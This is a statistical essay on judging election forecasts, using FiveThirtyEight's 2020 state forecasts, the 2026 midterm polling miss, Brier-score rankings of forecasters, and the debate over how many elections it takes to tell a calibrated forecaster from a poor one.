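*The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) tested FiveThirtyEight's final state forecasts of Trump's vote share while allowing for correlation between states. FiveThirtyEight published an 80% interval for each state and the District of Columbia. The researchers turned each interval into a bell curve and found the percentile at which the actual result fell. If the curves were right, each percentile would have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 29.

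The 51 results fell, on average, at the 69.5th percentile of their forecast distributions. If the results were independent, this average would have a standard deviation of about 4, so 69.5 would be almost five standard deviations above the expected 50. To allow for correlation, the researchers looked at how often each pair of states had backed the same presidential candidate from 1976 to 2016. From this they estimated that the number of states Trump would carry had a standard deviation of 3.7, about twice the 1.8 for independent states. They assumed that correlation would also double the standard deviation of the average percentile. This put the average 2.4 standard deviations too high, with a p-value of 0.016, and they rejected the hypothesis that all 51 distributions were accurate.

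That conclusion depends heavily on the doubling. A doubled standard deviation implies an average correlation of only 0.06 between states. Winners are probably a poor guide to the correlation in vote shares, because a safe state's winner rarely changes even when its vote moves with everyone else's. With a correlation of 0.10 or more, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. With a correlation of 0.28, the rough figure for Senate polls, a calibrated model would miss by this much in about one election in five. The researchers note that FiveThirtyEight did not disclose its model's correlations between states. A test with the model's own simulations would have avoided the need to assume a correlation.

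FiveThirtyEight underestimated Trump's share in 47 of the 51 places, by 1.9 points on average. The miss was 2.6 points in the states he won and 1.3 in the states he lost, so a single national term that moved every state equally would not have captured this difference. In Idaho, for example, he won 63.8% against a forecast of 59.5%.

The shared error had little effect on the number of correct calls. FiveThirtyEight's probabilities implied about 5.2 wrong calls in 56 contests, including five congressional districts that award their own electoral votes, and it made three. Most states were too lopsided for a two-point error to produce a wrong call. A shared error also partly cancels out in a count of upsets, because an unexpected swing to Trump makes upsets more likely where he trails and less likely where he leads. Counting correct winners is therefore a weak test of whether a model has allowed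 for shared errors.

### The polling miss of November 2026

The 2026 midterms produced a clear shared error. By Morris's figures, the average miss was 3.5 points of margin, compared with a typical 2.8 since 1998. Senate, House and governor races, taken separately, each had an average miss of 3.2 or 3.3 points. In the Senate, Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 contests.

If polls had no shared error and each race was equally likely to miss in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would happen about 0.4% of the time. Under the shared-error model above, it would happen in about half of all elections. The split is strong evidence that the polls had a shared error, but almost no evidence about whether a forecaster who had allowed for such an error was well calibrated.

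The size of the miss was also fairly ordinary. If a year's shared error averages 2.8 points in size, its standard deviation is 2.8 / 0.8 = 3.5 points. The 2026 miss was exactly one standard deviation, and a miss at least that large should happen in about a third of elections. Morris ranks it fourth since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016, which is consistent with that rate. He calls 2026 a bad year for the polls but not a historic one.

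Keeter, using unofficial results from the day after the election, also found that polls had understated Democrats in many of the major statewide races, most notably in Georgia and Texas. The error was in the same direction in Alaska's Senate race, which was still undecided then. The last forecast in Call the Map's *2026 Midterm Forecast, Polls & Maps* (2026) had the Democrat, Mary Peltola, ahead by 0.8 points. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reported that she led by 4.3 points in first-choice votes with an estimated 99% of votes counted.

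The national House vote gives one nearly direct measurement of the shared error in each election. The RealClearPolitics averages in the table come from Fisher (2026), *US midterms 2026*, for 2020 and from Stanton (2026), *Who will win the midterms?*, for 2022 and 2026. The 2026 result is the margin that Morris projected ten days after the election.

| Year | Final polling average | Result | Error |
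|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Democrats by about 7 | Democrats by 3 | Overstated Democrats by about 4 |
| 2022 | Republicans by 2.5 | Republicans by 2.8 | Overstated Democrats by 0.3 |
| 2026 | Democrats by 8.9 | Democrats by about 14 | Understated Democrats by about 5 |

By this measure, 2026 was worse than 2020. Rothschild reported that the 2026 miss was larger than those of 2016 and 2024, but Morris ranks it as smaller than 2016's. Rothschild compared the projected national House vote with one polling average, while Morris averaged the misses of the generic ballot and several kinds of individual race. A forecaster setting the size of a national error term should use the measure that matches what the model predicts.

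### Did the seat ranges contain the result?

A shared error is easy to see in a seat total. Democrats had won 260 House seats by 4 December (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to run-offs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*), so the final total will be between 260 and 262. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them.

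Call the Map's *2026 House forecast* (2026) gave a median of 235 Democratic seats and an 80% range of 212 to 261 on 31 October, based on 100,000 simulations of the whole House. *2026 Midterms* (johnbikis, 2026), a one-person composite of polls, markets and ratings, published ranges for both chambers on 27 October but did not state what probability they covered. Morris, quoted in Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), gave two Senate scenarios instead of a range. Democrats would win 54 seats if the polls missed as they had in the last two midterms and 50 if they missed as in recent presidential years.

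| Forecast | Democratic seats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Call the Map, House | 212–261 | 260 to 262, at the very edge |
| johnbikis, House | 222–242 | At least 18 seats above the range |
| johnbikis, Senate | 48–54 | 2 seats above the range |
| Morris, Senate scenarios | 50 or 54 | 2 seats above the higher one |

If Democrats win both Louisiana run-offs, the result will fall just outside Call the Map's 80% range. That would barely change how we judge the model, because a calibrated 80% range should miss one time in five, and 260 is already about 1.3 standard deviations above the median.

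The narrower House range is harder to defend. The composite forecast 233 Democratic seats and a 97% chance of control, which implies a standard deviation of about 8 seats if the errors follow a bell curve. That put 260 seats more than three standard deviations away, with a probability of roughly 1 in 2,000. A large enough miss in one election can show that a range was much too narrow, although a single election cannot confirm that a range is the right width.

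Morris's scenarios failed for a different reason. Neither had Democrats beating their polls by as much as Republicans did in 2016 or 2020. A forecaster who treats the direction of the next error as unknown should consider large misses in both directions.

Most of the House miss came from the national vote. Fisher cites estimates by FiftyPlusOne and by Ebanks and his coauthors that Democrats needed to win the national vote by about 4 points to take half the seats. They won it by about 14 and took 260 seats, or roughly 4 extra seats per point. A polling error of 5 points was therefore worth about 21 seats, most of the 25-seat gap between Call the Map's median and the result. Senate majorities are also exposed to shared errors. Morris warned on election morning, in *FINAL forecast* (2026), that a typical Senate polling error of about 3 points could move several seats at once.

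Agreement between forecasters did not protect them from error either. *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) describes how FiftyPlusOne turned the race ratings of three expert handicappers into seat forecasts. FiftyPlusOne simulated the election 20,000 times for each handicapper, adding a national error that moved every competitive race together. It based the size of that error on how far past midterm results had differed from the final ratings. The median forecasts were 235, 236 and 241 House seats, and the three sets of ratings averaged 52 Senate seats. All of these forecasts were too low. The handicappers read the same polls, so their errors were partly shared.

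The two chambers aren't independent tests either. On the eve of the election, Call the Map gave Democrats an 83% chance of winning the House, 62% of winning the Senate and 60% of winning both. If the chambers were independent, the chance of winning both would have been 51%. A forecaster whose ranges missed in both chambers therefore made closer to one mistake than two.

### Rival explanations

Morris blames the likely-voter models, and thinks those that relied most on past voting did worst. In his September and October surveys, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected margin of 14. His sample also included enough Trump voters who had switched. In the final poll, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters who were certain to vote backed Democrats, compared with 7% in a large survey of actual voters.

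Rothschild suggests that pollsters may have overcorrected for their earlier misses. Many firms now weight their samples by party or by how people voted last time, as nearly 70% of national polls did in 2024. That helps when the same kinds of people vote again, but if many Trump voters stay home, a sample matched to the 2024 electorate will be too Republican. This overlaps with Morris's explanation, since both involve pollsters expecting too many Trump voters to turn out. Nonresponse is a third possibility, although Keeter found that Democrats were keener to answer surveys, which would push the error in the opposite direction.

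The explanations have different implications for the next election. If past-vote weighting caused the miss, firms that keep using it could overstate Democrats when Trump voters return to the polls, and the shared error would change sign again.

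## Scoring win probabilities, and how many elections a verdict needs

Tests of spread and shared error need a forecaster's whole predicted distribution. But most readers see only a win probability, and most public rankings of forecasters score only that number.

### From a spread to a chance of winning

On a bell curve, a candidate's chance of winning depends only on the forecast lead divided by the predicted standard deviation, *σ*. With both in points of margin, a 4-point lead gives an 84% chance if *σ* is 4 and a 98% chance if *σ* is 2. A 2-point lead with a *σ* of 2 also gives 84%, so readers can't recover the lead or *σ* from the published chance alone.

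An analyst who checks a win probability only against the winner loses information about the size of the forecast's error. A candidate with a forecast lead of 4 points might lose by 0.1 points or by 15. Only the larger defeat is strong evidence that the forecast's standard deviation was too small, but each counts as one loss.

Suppose a model states that its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, but the true value is 4. The table shows roughly how many independent races it takes before the results are 20 times as likely under the true value as under the stated one.

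| Forecast lead | Chance with the true spread | Chance the model states | Races needed, using winners only | Races needed, using margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | No number is enough | 4 |
| 2 points | 69% | 84% | 43 | 4 |
| 4 points | 84% | 98% | 16 | 4 |
| 8 points | 98% | over 99.9% | 24 | 4 |
| 12 points | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 170 | 4 |

Both spreads give 50% in a tied race, so the winner doesn't help show which spread is right. The winner helps very little in a lopsided race, where both give near certainty. Even at leads of around 5 points, where the winner is most informative, an analyst who looks only at winners needs about four times as many races as one who uses margins.

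### Calibration charts

A calibration chart groups candidates by their forecast chance of winning and plots the share of each group who won against the group's average forecast chance. For a calibrated model, the points lie close to the diagonal.

FiftyPlusOne published such a chart from its backtest. Candidates given a 75% chance won about 82% of the time, so the model was slightly underconfident. On a bell curve, 75% corresponds to a lead of 0.67 standard deviations and 82% to a lead of 0.92, so a predicted spread about a third too wide would produce that gap.

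The gap could also be partly luck. It would take about 150 independent races for a gap of 7 percentage points to reach two standard errors. The chart pools forecasts from 200 days before each election up to election day, so a race that stays near 75% all autumn adds the same result to the group many times.

In the same backtest, the favourite lost in 83 of 2,129 House and Senate forecasts. The favourite's chance was below 65% in 75 of those defeats. No Senate candidate with a chance of 65% or more lost. This is another mild sign of underconfidence, because candidates with a 70 or 80% chance should lose occasionally.

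### The Brier score

The Brier score puts a set of probabilities and outcomes into one number:

Brier score = Σ( *p* − *y* )² / *N*,

where *p* is the stated chance, *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of events. Lower is better. A candidate with a 75% chance earns the forecaster 0.0625 by winning and 0.5625 by losing.

Suppose an event really has a chance *q* of happening. The forecaster scores (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so the average score is

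*q*(1 − *q*) + ( *p* − *q* )².

The first part is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong chance. It is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the Brier score is a proper score. A forecaster who correctly states a chance of *p* therefore has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.19 at 75% and 0.01 at 99%.

Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, graded his own site's forecasts against those of its rivals. A forecaster scores 0 only by stating 0% or 100% every time and never being wrong, so Morris is wrong to write that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0. FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a 79% chance of winning the Senate, and if that chance was exactly right, its expected score was 0.17. Morris also gives 0.25 as the score for random guesses, but that is the score for always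 stating 50%. A forecaster who tossed a coin and declared the result certain would average 0.5.

The Brier score is also a weak test of calibration on its own. In the backtest group with a stated chance of 75% and a success rate of 82%, the average score is 0.07² + 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.153. Miscalibration contributes only the first term, about 0.005, so if FiftyPlusOne had stated 82% for all those candidates, its score for the group would have improved by about 3%.

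### The 2026 rankings

Morris's first ranking covers a single event, control of the House. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. The last column shows the average score each forecast would earn over many repeats of the same election if the true chance of a Democratic majority were 90%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

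| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic House | Actual Brier score | Average score if the true chance was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 0.096 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 0.094 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 0.092 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 0.092 |
| The Economist | 93% | 0.005 | 0.091 |
| Split Ticket | 92% | 0.006 | 0.090 |
| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 | 0.090 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 | 0.094 |

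Scores on a single event always rank forecasters by the probability they gave the actual outcome, so once Democrats had won, the forecaster most confident in them came first. In the last column, FiftyPlusOne has the worst average and VoteHub the best, yet FiftyPlusOne would still finish first in nine elections out of ten. Nobody knows the true chance, and it may well have been 98%, but the ranking after a Democratic win would have been the same whatever it was.

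A forecast more confident of a Democratic win in the House would have scored better than FiftyPlusOne's. Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026* (2026) gave Democrats a 99% chance in the House, which scores 0.0001. Morris and Marriner had also published 99% for FiftyPlusOne on election morning, a point higher than the figure in the later ranking. The difference is trivial here, but such discrepancies are a reason to score a saved copy of each forecast.

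The Senate ranking has the same weakness. Silver Bulletin's 82% scored 0.032 and FiftyPlusOne's 79% scored 0.043. The Economist, which gave the parties roughly even odds, was among three forecasters who scored between 0.13 and 0.23. If Republicans had held the Senate, The Economist would have come first and Silver Bulletin last.

Morris also compared the forecasts day by day. From 1 August to election day, FiftyPlusOne's forecast of Senate control beat both Kalshi and Polymarket on all 95 days. Its House forecast beat Kalshi on all 95 days and Polymarket on 93. But each chamber had only one result. A forecaster who gives the Democrats a higher chance than the market every day will score better every day if the Democrats win, so the daily wins in each chamber should count as one success.

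The seat totals are a better test. *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate* (Morris, 2026) gives FiftyPlusOne's median forecast as 53 Senate seats and about 240 House seats. Democrats won 56 and at least 260. The House median was closer to the result than Call the Map's 235 but still about 20 seats too low, and the near-perfect score of 0.0003 does not reflect that miss. FiftyPlusOne's first forecast, from 3 August, missed by more. It put the House median at 230 seats with a range of 211 to 253 (FiftyPlusOne, *Election forecast*, 2026). The result fell outside that range, but the forecast's 85% chance of a majority still scored a respectable 0.02.

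### Who graded whom

Scores for individual races use many more results than scores for control of a chamber. The New York Times published a comparison of forecasts for individual races on 6 November. According to Morris's summary the same day, *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026), FiftyPlusOne had the best record over the whole campaign, but prediction markets did better on individual races in the final days. An independent comparison is more persuasive than a forecaster's assessment of itself, although this summary comes from the winner. A score that covers the whole campaign also favours whoever leaned the right way early, and it counts each race many times.

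Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people it calls Superforecasters, scored its own forecasts too. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covers 16 races on the day before the election and gives the company 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101. Five races account for the whole gap:

| Senate race | Good Judgment's chance for the Democrat | Polymarket's chance | Good Judgment's gain in Brier score |
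|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.06 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.05 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.04 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.02 |

The Democrat won all five, and Good Judgment was more optimistic about the Democrat in each. Democrats beat their polls in most Senate races that year, so this looks more like one correct judgement about the country than five about separate states.

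*Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (Blog @ Mark's Math, 2026) compares Polymarket with FLIPR, Silver Bulletin's model, neither of which is the author's own forecast. Across the 415 House races with a forecast from both sources and a result by 13 November, Polymarket scored 0.0249 and FLIPR 0.0285, where lower is better. To test whether the gap could be luck, the author redrew 415 races at random from the original set 100,000 times, allowing repeats, and measured how much the gap varied. It was about 1.5 standard errors from zero, and he concluded that Polymarket had an advantage but not a decisive one. The 1.5 may be too high, because redrawing races one at a time treats them as independent, and the three races with the largest differences were all in North Carolina.

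| Who did the grading | What they scored | Who came first |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, FiftyPlusOne | Control of the House | FiftyPlusOne |
| Morris, FiftyPlusOne | Control of the Senate | Silver Bulletin |
| Morris, FiftyPlusOne | Six measures combined | Silver Bulletin |
| The New York Times, as Morris reports it | Individual races over the whole campaign | FiftyPlusOne |
| The New York Times, as Morris reports it | Individual races in the final days | Prediction markets |
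| Good Judgment | 16 Senate races, one day before | Good Judgment, ahead of Polymarket |
| Blog @ Mark's Math | 415 House races, one day before | Polymarket, ahead of Silver Bulletin |

Four sources rank first, depending on the chamber, the date and the measure. Morris himself cautions that very small differences in modelling could have changed the ranking on House control.

### How safe seats flatter a score

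Race to the WH reports in *How the House Forecast Works* that it called 97.24% of races correctly. FiftyPlusOne's model called 96.2% of House races correctly in a backtest, with a Brier score of 0.029. These figures are hard to interpret because most House seats are safe.

Suppose a House has 400 safe seats and 35 close ones. Two forecasters both correctly give the favourite a 99.5% chance in every safe seat. In the close seats, the first can't tell who is favoured and gives each candidate 50%, while the second identifies the favourite and correctly gives that candidate 80%.

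| Expected result | States 50% in close seats | States 80% in close seats |
|---|---|---|
| Winners called correctly, out of 435 | 416 (96%) | 426 (98%) |
| Brier score, all 435 seats | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Brier score, 35 close seats | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The forecaster with no information about any contested seat calls 96% of winners correctly and gets the same Brier score as Polymarket in 2026. Considerable skill in the close seats improves the overall score by less than 0.01. The number of close seats also changes between elections, so comparing scores from different years mostly shows which year was easier to forecast.

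FLIPR's and Polymarket's scores differed by less than 0.001 in 289 of the 415 races compared, so the other 126 effectively decided the ranking. Call the Map got 442 of 473 winners right in 2026, or 93%, yet 31 of the 54 readers who entered its prediction game scored higher than its forecast. An analyst should therefore report one score for all races and another for a list of competitive races chosen before the election.

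### Why presidential forecasts may take decades to judge

In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) asked how long it would take to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. They made assumptions that favour a quick answer, namely that each forecaster has a fixed chance of being right, that elections are independent, and that a competing pundit picks the winner by tossing a coin. They calculated how many elections must pass before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit.

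| Forecaster's chance of calling the winner | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The third row matches FiveThirtyEight's record of three winners in four elections. After one election, a forecaster this accurate is ahead of the pundit 37.5% of the time, behind 12.5% of the time and tied the rest of the time.

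Their second calculation uses Brier scores. They assume that the favourite's true chance of winning is 89% in every election, the figure FiveThirtyEight gave Biden in 2020, and that one forecaster always states 89%. That forecaster needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who always states 50%, 100 years against someone who always states 70%, and 2,588 years against someone who always states 85%.

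The last figure is easy to check. The 89% forecaster has the better Brier score whenever favourites have won more than 87% of elections, the midpoint between the two forecasts. After *n* elections, the share of favourites who won has a standard deviation of √(0.89 × 0.11/*n*). That share has a 95% chance of exceeding 87% when *n* is about 650.

Grimmer and colleagues report the same waiting times for the average absolute error as for the Brier score, but that cannot be right. If the true chance is 89%, a forecaster who states 100% has the lowest average absolute error, so the measure favours exaggeration over the true probability. This problem does not affect their Brier results.

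State results add less evidence than their number suggests, because errors within an election are correlated. To measure how much they add, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew 1,000 elections from it, simulating every state together with the model's own correlations. They then compared that model's forecasts, which are exactly right in this simulation, with four others.

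| Competing forecast | Elections needed, Brier score on states | Elections needed, squared error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 model | 14 | 29 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 529 |
| The Economist | 21 | 302 |
| PredictIt, a prediction market | 22 | 33 |

Scoring forecasts state by state shortens the wait, but the shortest wait is still 56 years. The real wait would be longer, because the simulation assumes that politics and polling never change. State scores also measure something slightly different from national ones, since a forecaster can do better on the average state and worse on the national winner if the errors fall in large swing states.

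There is no clear answer in the historical record either. Forecasts based on polls were more accurate than those based on the economy and incumbency in 2008 and 2012, and less accurate in 2016 and 2020. Their average errors in two-party vote share over the four elections were 0.9 and 1.0 points, respectively.

### Gelman's reply

In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), Gelman agreed that the data will never be enough to choose between reasonable forecasts, but he rejected the claim that forecasts might take decades to beat a coin toss. Forecasters predict both winners and margins, and the coin toss looks competitive only because recent presidential elections have been close. Forecasting a tie in 1984 or 1996 would have been ridiculous.

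Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who was right 85% of the time and started in 1980 could not expect to clearly outperform the coin-tossing pundit until 2028. Gelman replied that this again counts only whether the forecaster picked the winner. A model that puts a candidate well ahead and gets the margin right to within a couple of points has shown more than that it can pick the winner.

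Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, added that someone forecasting by coin toss wouldn't know that Wyoming is safely Republican. He suggested a benchmark that is harder to beat, a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time, with some random error. The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed measuring a model's accuracy by the profits of an imaginary trader who bets on a prediction market according to the model's probabilities. He suspects that a trader using coin-toss probabilities would lose very large sums.

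Comparing forecast and actual state vote shares shows almost immediately whether a model beats a coin toss. In Idaho in 2020, FiveThirtyEight underestimated Trump's vote share by 4.3 points, while a forecast of 50% would have underestimated it by 13.8 points.

They are much less useful for judging whether a model states the right uncertainty, which is harder. Suppose a model's national error has a true standard deviation of 4 points of margin. The table applies the earlier 20-to-1 standard to presidential elections, assuming a forecast lead of 4 points in each.

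| National error the model states | Using the winner only | Using the national margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points, half the true size | 16 elections, about 65 years | 4 elections, 15 years |
| 3 points, three quarters of the true size | 131 elections, about 520 years | 30 elections, about 120 years |

Using vote margins shortens the wait for a verdict by a factor of more than four, so Gelman is right that counting only winners exaggerates the problem. But it could still take a century to detect that a model understates its national error by a quarter, which supports the broader claim by Grimmer and colleagues.

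Adding the states does not change the last column, because each election has only one national error, and that error largely decides who wins the presidency or a chamber. The states mainly help test the race-specific part of the spread, which one election can already test fairly well. Adding the midterms would halve the wait if the same model and the same error applied to both kinds of election.

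Data can still rule out extreme models. Gelman gives the example of the forecasts that put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 at 99%. Her defeat had a 1% probability under those forecasts, and was 29 times as likely under a forecast that gave her a 71% chance.

### Forecasters' incentives

When nobody can check calibration quickly, a forecaster who states the wrong uncertainty faces few consequences. Gelman, Hullman, Wlezien and Morris argued in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020) that incentives can then push the uncertainty a forecaster publishes up or down.

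A proper score rewards honesty on average, but ranking gives a forecaster who cares only about finishing first a reason to exaggerate. If the true chance is 90%, stating 98% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.090 to 0.096 but beats every more cautious rival nine times out of ten. FiftyPlusOne also had a commercial reason to care about its ranking, since it makes most of its money selling its data to customers such as financial firms and campaigns.

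Fear of embarrassment pushes forecasters the other way, toward less confident forecasts, because people remember when a 99% favourite loses, while no single result can discredit a 60% forecast. A wide spread also protects the reputation of polling. Morris writes that FiftyPlusOne wants to reduce the shock of polling errors so that people don't lose faith in polls, and he regards the underconfidence in its backtest as reassuring. But he also boasts in a section heading of his 2026 review that FiftyPlusOne was the most confident forecaster on the House.

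Forecasters can reduce these temptations by committing to a test before they know the result. In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King published their data and methods with their 2026 forecasts and said they would evaluate the model once every race was decided. They also warned readers not to judge the central estimates without their uncertainty.
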